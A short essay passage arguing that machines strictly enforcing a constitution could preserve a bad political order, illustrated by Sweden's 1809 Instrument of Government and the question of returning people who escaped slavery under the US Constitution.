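Machines that strictly enforced a constitution could preserve a bad order as easily as a good one. Sweden became a democracy while its constitution, the Instrument of Government of 1809, still said that the king ruled, because politicians quietly stopped following it. Machines that strictly enforced it would have kept the king in power until parliament and the crown agreed to amend it. If James Madison had been alive in 1850 and been asked whether the US Constitution required the return of people who had escaped slavery, he would presumably have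 said yes.
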